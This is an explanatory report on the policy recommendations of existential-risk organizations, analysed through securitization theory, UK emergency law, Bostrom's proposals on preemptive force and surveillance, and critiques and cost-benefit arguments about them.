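# What existential-risk organizations actually recommend to governments

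## Who these organizations are, and how to tell an emergency measure from a routine reform

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into academic use in 2002. The most commonly cited examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not it threatens extinction. A pandemic that killed several hundred million people would be a global catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. Most writers on the subject would count a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe, even if it killed nobody.

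Since the 2000s, a small group of organizations has worked to reduce these risks, and much of their work is advising governments. Critics say that talk of human survival prepares the way for emergency rule. Checking that claim against the advice requires deciding which organizations to include and what counts as an emergency measure.

### University centres, think tanks and campaign groups

In this report, an existential-risk organization is one whose stated purpose is to reduce existential or global catastrophic risk, even if it works on only one such risk. The definition excludes general think tanks with pandemic programmes, government agencies, and AI companies with safety teams, however much they publish on the same dangers. It is crude in borderline cases, but it can be applied without guessing at an organization's motives.

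The university centres mainly produce research, though their staff also brief officials and give evidence to parliaments. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It closed on 16 April 2024, after the university's Faculty of Philosophy had kept it from hiring or raising money for several years. At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012.

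Think tanks write more directly for officials. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett set up the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States in 2011. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in London, began as Alpenglow and was publishing under its present name by 2021. Global Shield, founded in the early 2020s, presses governments to prepare for all kinds of catastrophe together, which emergency planners call an "all-hazards" approach.

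Campaign groups address the public and elected politicians as well as officials. Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. ControlAI, a British group that works only on AI, started in 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute fits the category less neatly. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its first aim was to hasten superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. By the rule above, it became an existential-risk organization only some years later, when its purpose changed to preventing such a system from doing harm. It worked mostly on technical research until 2024, when it turned chiefly to policy and public persuasion.

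These organizations share founders, funders and staff, so when several of them recommend the same thing, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected organizations would be. Individuals also wrote much of the early theory under their own names. Bostrom's first papers on the subject, for example, are older than his institute.

### Securitization

The standard academic account of the critics' worry is the theory of securitization. Securitizing an issue means presenting it as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures it would otherwise refuse. Ole Wæver sketched the idea in a 1989 working paper, and Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed it into a full theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Scholars call them the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where they worked.

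*Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, describes the steps of securitization. A speaker, usually a person or body with some authority, declares that a danger threatens the existence of something valuable (the "referent object"), such as a state, nation, economy or ecosystem. The speaker addresses an audience, which may be the public, a parliament or other members of an elite. If the audience accepts both the danger and the proposed remedy, the speaker can take extraordinary measures that the usual rules would have blocked. If the audience is unmoved, the speaker has only made a "securitizing move", and the usual rules still apply.

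The mechanism comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences perform an action. A person who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it. For the Copenhagen School, declaring something a matter of survival similarly moves it out of ordinary politics, where parties argue over budgets and priorities, and makes argument look like dangerous delay. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction for lawyers, contrasts terrorism with road accidents. Traffic kills far more people each year, yet most societies tolerate it, while governments since September 2001 have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war.

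In this theory, a true warning can securitize an issue as effectively as a false one. Evidence that engineered pandemics or advanced AI could kill billions would therefore not answer a critic who uses this framework, because the critic is concerned with the measures the warning is used to justify. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde themselves thought that in the long run it was generally better to bring issues back into normal political bargaining.

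Existential-risk organizations closely match the opening of this sequence. They name a threat to existence, and their referent object is humanity as a whole, the largest available. They fit the later steps less well. Buzan and colleagues allowed that lobbyists and pressure groups could be securitizing actors, but Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, reserves that role for those who can act on the threat themselves or order others to act. She calls a pressure group's warning a "securitizing request". Her distinction is useful here because it separates what an organization requests from what a government does. If a think tank asks a minister to close a laboratory, the minister may do so, do something milder, or do nothing.

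### Governing by risk, and whether emergencies need extraordinary measures

Warnings of disaster can also lead to undramatic policy. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, disagreed with scholars who thought that climate change had become a security matter in the Copenhagen sense. He argued that the politics of risk has its own logic. A threat is a direct cause of harm, and the natural response is defence. A risk, in his usage, lies in the conditions that make harm possible, and the response is to govern those conditions. For example, a government can defend against an army massing at the border, but it can only respond to dependence on one gas pipeline by building storage, finding other suppliers and practising for a cut-off.

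Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, write that securitization leads to defence, urgency and short exceptional measures, while what Corry calls riskification leads to resilience, preparedness, adaptation and long-term precaution. Much of what an existential-risk organization might want from a government, such as better forecasting or larger medical stockpiles, sounds like riskification, even when the accompanying report opens by warning of the end of the world.

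That pairing of alarming language with modest policy has precedents. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, an article on global climate politics, reports that apocalyptic climate talk rarely leads to exceptional measures and mostly produces piecemeal, technocratic risk management. The article attributes this to a politics that mixes the logics of security and risk, which scholars tend to keep apart. The tone of a policy document's introduction is therefore poor evidence about the measures in its annex.

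Governing by risk has dangers too, as Corry acknowledges. Risk-management programmes aim at permanent change, whereas an emergency is supposed to end. Morsut and Engen connect these programmes with "societal engineering", the deliberate steering of how the public thinks and acts. A measure described as routine can therefore still be harmful. A permanent office that collects data on everyone might, over thirty years, damage civil liberty more than a week-long curfew.

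More basically, scholars apply these labels differently to the same events. Baele and Thomson call the response to Covid-19 a textbook case of securitization because presidents and prime ministers declared war on a virus and then imposed lockdowns and curfews. Morsut and Engen use the same lockdowns to illustrate riskification, arguing that the authorities explained their measures openly and the public largely saw them as legitimate. Both readings are defensible, because the first is based on the speeches and the severity of the measures, and the second on how the authorities governed. But if both labels can apply to a national lockdown, they will not sort several decades of policy recommendations.

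Floyd challenges the assumption that securitization must end in something extraordinary. She finds the 1998 book inconsistent. In some passages Buzan and his co-authors make emergency action a defining component of securitization; in others they require only that someone argue for an existential threat in a way that would legitimate breaking the rules. She also notes that liberal democracies often meet threats with ordinary instruments. Under her definition, securitization occurs when someone with the power to act identifies a threat that justifies a response, that person or a subordinate changes their behaviour, and the person with the power to act cites the threat to justify the change. The response can be entirely routine, and the threat need not be existential. The audience need not consent either, since governments sometimes act against the wishes of the people they say they are protecting.

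On this account, a health minister who warned of a pandemic and cited the warning when buying more masks would have securitized pandemics. That may well describe how officials use the word "security". But it means we can't tell from securitization alone whether ordinary law has been affected, which is what the critics of existential-risk organizations worry about.

Floyd does, however, define what counts as exceptional in liberal democracies. On her definition, a measure is exceptional if a parliament passes a new law that people regard as permissible only because of the threat, if it grants emergency powers, or if the state uses its security apparatus or existing emergency legislation on a problem it has not handled that way before. Anything a government can do under existing non-emergency law is non-exceptional. This definition is much wider than the older one, which goes back to the German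 jurist Carl Schmitt and in which an executive alone decides both that an emergency exists and what to do about it.

### The four classes and the five questions

The test used throughout is this reference's own tool, and none of the scholars above proposed it. It sets aside how frightening a recommendation sounds and sorts it by what it would do in law. There are four classes:

- **Routine reform** changes budgets, offices, plans, assessments or reporting, through ordinary government.
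- **Coercive regulation** consists of licences, bans and penalties that ordinary legislation imposes and that courts and regulators apply.
- **An emergency power** is a power written into law that lies unused until a stated danger arises, and then lets ministers act quickly.
- **A measure outside ordinary law** is force, suspended rights or secret action that rests on the threat as its justification and not on normal legal authority.

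Five questions distinguish an emergency measure from a routine reform: what its legal basis is, what triggers it, how long it lasts, who can review it, and whose rights it limits. The table gives the answers one would typically expect for each type.

| Class | Legal basis | Trigger | Duration | Review | Rights it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reform | Existing law, a budget or an ordinary act | The calendar, or a decision to reorganize | Until a government changes it | Parliament, auditors, the press | Few or none |
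| Coercive regulation | Ordinary legislation | An activity that the law restricts | Until repeal, or an end date in the law | Regulators, appeal bodies, courts | Those of the people or firms that carry on the activity |
| Emergency power | A statute already in force | A finding that the stated danger has arisen | Usually short, with renewal | Parliament, often after the fact, and courts | Potentially those of anyone in the area or industry |
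| Measure outside ordinary law | The threat itself | The judgement of whoever acts | As long as that person or state chooses | Nobody with a secure power to stop it | Potentially anyone's |

This report classifies each measure separately, because a single document can contain measures of several classes. A bill might create an advisory office, a licence and a ministerial power to shut something down, and calling the whole bill either an emergency measure or a routine reform would hide most of what matters about it. Some proposals also leave out details such as when a power ends or whether its use can be appealed. A shutdown power with no end date and no appeal differs from one that lapses after a month, even if the organization that drafted it never considered either question.

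Floyd objects that Corry has the scholar decide from outside whether officials are "doing" security or risk, without regard to how the officials understand their own conduct. The objection also applies to the four classes, which are an outsider's categories too. But the classes do not describe what anyone believes they are doing. An evacuation order requires residents to leave even if the minister sincerely thinks of it as routine good management.

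Readers will probably agree about the ends of the scale but disagree about coercive regulation and emergency powers. On Schmitt's view, only measures outside ordinary law are exceptional, because in every other class the executive acts under rules that a legislature made. Floyd's definition also covers emergency powers and perhaps a good deal of coercive regulation, since a licensing law that nobody would tolerate without the threat is a new law of just the kind she describes. The way a law passes can make it harder to classify. Paul Roe, whom Floyd discusses, argued that fast-tracked legislation can itself belong to extraordinary politics. Floyd also quotes an opposing view from the legal scholar Austin Sarat, that a parliament preserves the rule of law when it spells out in statute what the government may do in a crisis. No definition will settle this disagreement, so the test keeps the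 two disputed classes separate, which lets readers draw the line in either place and still use the results.

### A worked example: flooding

Flood policy in the United Kingdom is a clear contrast. Every year the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence in England, reports on what it and other authorities have done about flood and coastal erosion risk. Its *Flood and coastal erosion risk management report* (2025) covers April 2024 to March 2025 and includes the work of councils, drainage boards, water companies and highways authorities. The series also records local flood authorities' progress on their own strategies and registers of flood defences (Environment Agency, 2012).

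Section 18 of the Flood and Water Management Act 2010 requires the report. The end of the reporting year triggers it, and the duty continues until Parliament repeals it. Anyone can read the report and complain about it, and it limits nobody's rights. It is a clear example of routine reform, and the risk assessments used in local flood planning are routine too.

Suppose instead that a river is about to flood a town and ministers want to order everyone to leave. In practice they would look first for a narrower law, but the general power of last resort is in Part 2 of the United Kingdom's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Under section 20, the monarch may make emergency regulations on ministers' advice, and a senior minister may make them alone if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay. Section 22 allows these regulations to require people to move from a specified place, so ministers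 would be using a power that Parliament had created well before the emergency.

Ministers can make emergency regulations under the Act only if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. New provision must be necessary to deal with the emergency, and the need must be urgent. Whoever makes the regulations must also declare in writing that they are proportionate and compatible with human rights law. These conditions constrain ministers, but the statutory test is whether the minister "is satisfied" that they hold, so the person who wants the power also decides whether they are met.

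The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, or seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses vote to approve them. The two Houses can also amend or cancel them. If Parliament is away for more than a few days, it has to come back. Ministers may make new regulations when the old ones run out, so emergency rules can last longer than 30 days, but each new set needs its own votes. Courts can also review the regulations and strike them down, because for human rights purposes the Act treats them as subordinate legislation, even where they alter an Act of Parliament.

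Residents would lose the freedom to stay in their homes, and anyone who refused to leave could face up to three months in prison or a fine. The same Part allows ministers to requisition or destroy property, with or without compensation, to ban assemblies and travel, and to set aside other statutes. They may not conscript people, prohibit strikes, change criminal procedure, or amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 itself.

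The evacuation order is therefore an emergency power. It is severe, and it has a statutory basis, a trigger, an expiry date and two kinds of reviewer. For the same river, a law that forbade building on the flood plain without a permit, and fined violators, would be coercive regulation. If soldiers emptied the town on a minister's telephone call, without regulations or any other lawful authority, or kept residents out after every legal power to do so had lapsed, that would be a measure outside ordinary law. All four cases could involve the same flood, the same fear and the same wish to save lives.

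The Act also shows why individual measures, rather than whole statutes, should be classed as emergency or routine. Part 1, as the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) describes it, obliges police, fire, ambulance and other local services to assess risks, write plans and keep the public informed. These duties apply every day. Ministers have never used the emergency powers in Part 2, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a call for views that opened in July 2026. Even during Covid-19, governments preferred laws for particular kinds of crisis, whose limits Parliament had already examined. The official Covid-19 inquiry has since recommended a review of whether Part 2 could serve as a stopgap at the start of a serious emergency, until Parliament passes a more specific law with its own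 safeguards.

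## 2002 to 2023: extraordinary measures in the theory, and the objection to them

The Civil Contingencies Act sets out who may act in an emergency, for how long, and what they may never do. Nick Bostrom had no particular statute or government in mind when he considered preemptive war, universal surveillance and world government in the founding papers on existential risk. He attached conditions to all three, and much of the policy advice around them is mundane.

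### Force as a last resort

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom made some tentative recommendations, most of them routine reforms. He wanted more research on existential risks, complaining that scholars had written less about them than about the dung fly. He also wanted more money for asteroid-tracking programmes, and a public watchdog that could commission reviews of hazardous physics experiments before they went ahead. Against pandemics he suggested better disease monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes and rehearsals of emergency quarantine. He thought that spending a larger share of defence budgets on such work would probably be cost-effective even if one ignored the risk of extinction.

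One very different recommendation was Bostrom's call for "a last-resort readiness for preemptive action", which he illustrated with nanotechnology. In his example, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Designs for self-replicating devices that could destroy the biosphere may already be on the internet. A defence is much harder to build than the devices, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers because most of the research is public. Bostrom concluded that the only option would be to stop the technology from spreading until a defence was in place. He hoped that most countries would accept regulation and monitoring. A coalition would put pressure on those that refused and, if all persuasion failed, use or threaten force.

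He limited the case for force to situations where inaction would very probably lead to existential catastrophe. The intervention should only reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and it might be right to compensate the people of the country attacked, since many of them would bear little or no blame. Within those limits, he argued that the need to save humanity overrides the ordinary prohibition on violating another state's sovereignty. In his view, a state that merely decides to develop the technology without adequate regulation has already committed an act of aggression.

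Judged by the five questions, this measure is outside ordinary law. The Civil Contingencies Act also includes tests of necessity and proportionality, but under the Act Parliament and the courts can overrule the minister, and the regulations expire. Bostrom's coalition decides for itself whether the conditions hold. At the time, he was calling for people to think through the moral case in advance, not for a war. He doubted that democracies could act decisively against an unseen danger without some public support, so he wanted to prepare what securitization theory calls an audience.

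In the paper, Bostrom also listed surveillance among the technologies that societies should pursue vigorously, because it would make necessary regulation easier to enforce. In a footnote, he conceded that dictators could use it and asked for the "two-way transparency" that the writer David Brin had proposed, in which citizens can watch the agencies that watch them.

### An argument with no ceiling

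In the assembler scenario, disaster is close to certain. Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom published an argument that also applies to very small risks. He calculated that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of normal length could follow. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. His larger estimates include settlement of other planets and minds that run on computers. With those estimates, he wrote, one might argue that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion people alive now.

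From this he drew a rule, "maxipok", to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He described it as a rule of thumb, acknowledged other moral ends, and noted unsolved problems in reasoning about extremely small probabilities. The argument also ranks goals without settling how to achieve them. But it sets no limit on what living people should give up if some means would work.

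Bostrom saw part of the danger himself. He warned in the same paper that "speculative risk-mongering" could serve as a pretext for aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies and restrictions on civil liberties, and could easily increase existential risk. He suggested in a footnote that as people worry more about extinction, they should worry less about smaller dangers, such as the occasional terrorist attack, so that total fear stays roughly constant. In another footnote, he warned that a system able to monitor the entire world population would, without adequate safeguards, create a risk of permanent totalitarian rule. Yet he also thought that some future dangers might require every state to monitor and regulate each significant group or individual in its territory.

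### The urn of inventions

The best-known version of that thought is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which Bostrom expanded an image he had used in 2013. He compares technological discovery to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilization that invents it.

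His main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb, which in reality needs rare material that is expensive to make. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might then ban all research in nuclear physics, or try to get rid of all glass, metal or sources of electric current. Societies might break into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the materials to build more.

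The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. No authority can reliably solve the worst coordination problems between states. And people have varied motives, so somebody will misuse whatever is available. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, an online summary of the paper, gives the threshold for devastation as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well short of extinction. The remedies in the 2019 paper therefore guard against global catastrophe in general, and a reader can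 accept or reject them without any view about the value of future generations.

Each missing capacity has its own remedy. Preventive policing deals with the easy bomb, which a single person could set off. Global governance deals with dangers that arise between states, such as a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first, or a profitable process whose small harms add up across the world. A world government, a dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation between states could provide it. Protection against every kind of black ball would require both policing and governance.

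The policing could be extremely intrusive. In one version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. State employees called "freedom officers" monitor the recordings and can send drones or police, while AI monitors the officers to prevent misuse. According to a box of policy implications in the paper, worldwide surveillance would in some scenarios have to be running before anyone invents the dangerous technology. The scheme is hard to place in the four classes. It would count as coercive regulation if legislatures enacted it and courts could review it, but as a measure outside ordinary law if a dominant power imposed it on the world. Either way, it would limit everyone's rights without an emergency to trigger it or an obvious end date.

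Bostrom did not say that governments should build it now. He treated the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, as the forum commentary *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* points out. In a passage that *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* reproduces, he also said his reasoning gave a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. Still, he published in *Global Policy*, a journal for people interested in government, and in a popular article of 2021 he urged readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to stabilize civilization.

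### The objection from inside the field

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's own institute and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021), a long critique of such ideas. They called the field's dominant school the "techno-utopian approach" and traced it to three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that moving beyond the present human form has value. Total utilitarianism holds that a world is better the more well-being it contains, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the long-run future. A revised version appeared as a book chapter in 2024.

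They argue that the approach is undemocratic because few people share those beliefs. In one survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are a much smaller group. Yet a few research centres in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, with substantial funding from very rich donors, advise governments about risks that everybody bears. This objection concerns who gives the advice, so it would apply as much to a proposal for better asteroid telescopes as to one for martial law.

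Cremer and Kemp also worry about "response risk", the chance that a remedy does more harm than good. Someone who expects a future of astronomical value could justify almost any sacrifice to protect it. Cremer and Kemp do not accuse most believers of wanting to do so, but they point out that Stalin used communism to justify brutal dictatorship, though Marx had not intended it to be used that way.

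The objection is partly right as a matter of logic, because Bostrom's 2013 arithmetic sets no limit on the measures it could justify. But it justifies a surveillance state only if the surveillance would work and would not create a comparable danger. Cremer and Kemp reject both premises. They report little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and they note that the militaries, technology firms and powerful states that would run it often build the dangerous technologies themselves. Bostrom's own definition of existential risk also includes permanent tyranny, so anyone who applies his arithmetic consistently has to count a possible world dictatorship against surveillance. The theory could then forbid the freedom tag as easily as require it, depending on estimates for which nobody has good data.

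Much of the disagreement is about whether societies can refuse a technology. Bostrom regarded halting technological development as hardly realistic, and if he is right, control has to fall on the people who might use the inventions. Cremer and Kemp think he and others gave up on prohibition too early. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, and a 1976 convention against hostile environmental modification seems to have curtailed further research. This one success, with a technology of doubtful military value, shows that universal surveillance is not the only alternative to doing nothing, though it doesn't prove that governments could suppress a nuclear bomb that was easy to make. The bans and moratoriums that Cremer and Kemp favor are also coercive regulation.

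Cremer and Kemp take their examples of surveillance and preemptive strikes from Bostrom's academic papers and his popular article, but they criticize an organization's recommendations for leaving AI developers too free. The one organizational document they examine for its AI policy is *Future Proof* (2021), a report for British policymakers from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They complain that it favoured research into safe advanced AI over delaying, stopping or democratically controlling the technology.

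### How governments have used emergencies

Cremer and Kemp add a historical argument to their philosophical one. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to danger with emergency powers that reinforce their own authority, and they expect the threat of human extinction to be an ideal excuse for such powers. Their examples include the decline of the Roman Republic, the fall of the Weimar Republic, and the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That law allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without criminal prosecution and supported a surveillance network whose extent became public only in 2013.

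Nuclear weapons are Cremer and Kemp's most relevant case, because the danger really was a global catastrophe. The threat of sudden attack led the United States to give the president sole power to launch a nuclear strike, and to surround its weapons programme with unprecedented secrecy. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry calls the arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy". Cremer and Kemp judge that these changes made the country less democratic and not necessarily safer. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that deaths rose with the number of emergency provisions an executive used, even after the researchers controlled for the size and severity of the disaster. That correlation is suggestive, but governments that use many emergency powers may differ in other ways, such as the quality of their ordinary disaster services.

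This history shows that states abuse emergencies often enough that anyone who proposes a new power should plan for abuse, though not that states always do it. British ministers, for example, have left Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act unused for over two decades. Existential-risk organizations caused none of these episodes, which were the work of governments and armed forces and mostly happened before the organizations existed.

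Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on the field's recommendations and a wider public to approve them, partly because they expect voters to reject extreme measures. But an elected Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks. They could fairly answer that Congress acted out of haste and fear, without the kind of deliberation they propose. The safeguard would then depend on people having time and information before they decide, and an emergency takes away both.

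### When survival becomes a trump card

*Menschheit als Argument* ("Humanity as an Argument") (Schmelzle, 2020) offers an explanation of why a threat to humanity would loosen restraints more than a threat to a nation does. Schmelzle, a political theorist at Goethe University Frankfurt, asks what would happen to politics if many people came to believe that humanity faced a danger that was foreseeable, preventable and existential.

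In ordinary security debates, he observes, opponents can reply that safety is one value among several. Germans campaigning against the storage of telephone and internet records, for example, used the slogan "Freedom instead of fear". That reply is weaker when the survival of civilization is at stake, because survival is a "metavalue" on which freedom, art, science and every other value depend. Arguments that appeal to humanity's survival can therefore narrow debate by making dissent look illegitimate, and justify new state powers by making almost any measure seem proportionate.

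They can also weaken governments. If a state claims authority because it keeps people safe, people may conclude that it loses that authority when it fails to. Citizens may then act for themselves. Schmelzle mentions environmental activists in Manchester who damaged about 80 large cars. States may also act against each other, because sovereignty offers a country less protection once another government believes that its domestic conduct endangers humanity. Schmelzle notes that scholars already debate whether wars to prevent climate damage could be legitimate. The strike Bostrom discusses, on the country with the assembler, follows the same reasoning.

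Schmelzle's argument requires people to believe in an existential danger, but the danger need not be real. He presents a set of scenarios, supported with examples from terrorism, climate change and Covid-19, and does not examine what existential-risk organizations asked governments to do. His "almost any cost" claim also depends on people accepting that a measure is necessary. A citizen who agrees that survival matters more than privacy can still deny that cameras would make survival more likely.

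He recommends early prevention, so that nobody has to choose between liberty and survival later. That favours the asteroid surveys and vaccine programmes at the mild end of Bostrom's list. It is also difficult for campaigners, because winning support for prevention usually involves spreading the belief whose effects he fears.

### Cost-benefit analysis as a limit

Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend far more on preventing catastrophe, but in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* they concede that the longtermist case for doing so supports policies that are too extreme. They argue that if it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in existential risk. Governments might pay researchers large salaries to abandon slightly dangerous work, or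 build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. They would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts to fund these measures. Shulman and Thornley say that no democratic government could keep such a policy and that there are clear moral objections to imposing one.

Shulman and Thornley propose that governments use standard cost-benefit analysis instead and fund any measure whose benefits, mainly to people alive now, exceed its costs. American agencies have had to analyse major regulations this way since the Reagan administration. To put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death, agencies use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley use $7 million because it is the lowest figure in the US Department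 of Transportation's range.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, out of a world population below nine billion. They take their risk estimates for the next century mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
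|---|---|---|
| Risk of a global catastrophe in 100 years | 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) | About 17% |
| Risk in one decade, if it is constant | 1 − 0.83<sup>1/10</sup> | About 1.85% |
| An American's risk of dying in one this decade | 5/9 × 1.85%, less a little for other causes of death | About 1% |
| Fall in that risk if a package of measures cuts catastrophe risk by 0.1 percentage points | 5/9 × 0.1 | About 0.055 points |
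| American lives saved, in expectation | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7% a year | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> | $646 billion |
| Cost of the package over the decade | Estimates for each measure, rounded up | Under $400 billion |

About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if future people are given no weight. With assumptions the paper describes as more realistic (a 0.5 percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

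The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. The first three rows show the danger, but they aren't used to calculate the benefit, which depends on how much the package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to accept that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points, or one world in 1,600. If Ord's estimates are roughly right, breaking even means removing about a thirtieth of the decade's risk, which seems modest. If the true risk is ten times lower, the package would have to remove a third of it. The pandemic measures are easier to defend, because the cost of Covid-19 alone can justify them. At $16 trillion for the United States, cutting the yearly chance of a similar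 pandemic by 0.2 points is worth $32 billion a year.

The package is nearly all routine reform, and none of it requires emergency powers. The spending would include protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, research on AI safety, and a network to test rivers and wastewater for new pathogens.

The calculation limits how much sacrifice can be demanded, at least for anyone who agrees to be bound by it, but it does much less to prevent the abuse of power. Shulman and Thornley mostly want to rule out excessive burdens on taxpayers, along with overcautious regulation, while Cremer and Kemp are worried about surveillance, secrecy and force, some of which cost little. Suppose a compulsory monitoring scheme cut the risk by the same 0.1 points for $100 billion. By the figures above, it would pass unless Americans would on average pay more than about $1,650 each to be free of it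 for the decade. Cost-benefit analysis can include lost privacy, but only by putting a price on it, and a majority who mildly favoured the scheme could outweigh a minority whom it harmed badly. The calculation sets only a spending limit, so safeguards such as an end date for the monitoring and a court with the power to stop it would have to come from elsewhere.

Shulman and Thornley do ask longtermists to pledge, in private as well as in public, not to lobby governments for more than cost-benefit analysis supports. The only addition they allow is whatever citizens will pay out of moral concern. If Americans would give $5 a year each to help civilization recover from a disaster, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Shulman and Thornley do not mention Cremer and Kemp, but their proposal partly answers the complaint about unrepresentative values, because the public's preferences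 would set the budget. However, officials would infer those preferences from surveys and from the extra wages that people accept for dangerous jobs, rather than from the deliberation that Cremer and Kemp asked for. The estimates of risk would still come largely from the same small field.

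## 2014 to 2022: risk registers, chief risk officers and foresight

From 2014 to 2022, existential-risk organizations put much of their effort into getting governments to list extreme risks, estimate them, and make somebody responsible for them. These steps come before cost-benefit analysis, which can help a treasury decide how much to spend on a danger once officials have noticed and measured it. Much of this work was British. In 2014 Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute contributed a chapter on existential risk from new technologies to the annual report of the government's chief scientific adviser. By 2021 their colleagues were publishing proposals that named departments, staff numbers and budgets.

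### How 107 ideas became three

The Global Priorities Project, a small Oxford group with close ties to the institute, wanted proposals that diplomats could use. In 2016, with funding from Finland's foreign ministry, its researchers collected 107 ideas from their own discussions and from workshops with outside experts. They discarded duplicates and ideas that were too vague to act on or did not concern the international community. Each researcher scored the rest for difficulty, likely value and the resources already going into the problem. They narrowed the list to 17, then to six, and finally to the three recommendations in the project's *Existential Risk* (2017).

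One proposal was to develop rules for research on solar radiation management, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. The paper predicted that governments would be tempted to use it once warming became expensive, because no other known method is both quick and cheap. But if a thick veil of particles in the stratosphere were masking the effect of greenhouse gases, and a war interrupted the programme for more than a few months, temperatures would rise very fast. The paper supported low-risk experiments, with international oversight of field tests that could harm other countries. It described a legal regime for computer modelling as excessive, and took no position on rules for actual use. It also did not choose between a voluntary code of conduct for scientists, which would be routine reform, and a treaty enforced through national law, which would be coercive regulation.

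Another recommendation was for international exercises to rehearse the response to an engineered pandemic. The last was to draw diplomats' attention to existential risk in general, through measures such as a UN General Assembly resolution, further reports, training courses, official representatives for future generations, and a UN office to coordinate work on existential risk. These are routine reforms, and the authors acknowledged that governments could adopt all of them without any tangible result. A weak office might do harm if other officials decided that the problem was no longer their responsibility. Sweden, Finland and Wales had tried various ways of representing future generations, but the authors found little evidence about whether such institutions worked.

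They also considered making it a crime against humanity to create a significant risk of human extinction through recklessness and negligence. The International Criminal Court can try only completed acts against an identifiable group, so under present law a prosecutor would have to wait until the catastrophe had happened. They decided against recommending this form of coercive regulation because amending the court's statute would be very difficult and several important states had never ratified it. They did not say it would be wrong to punish people for imposing such risks.

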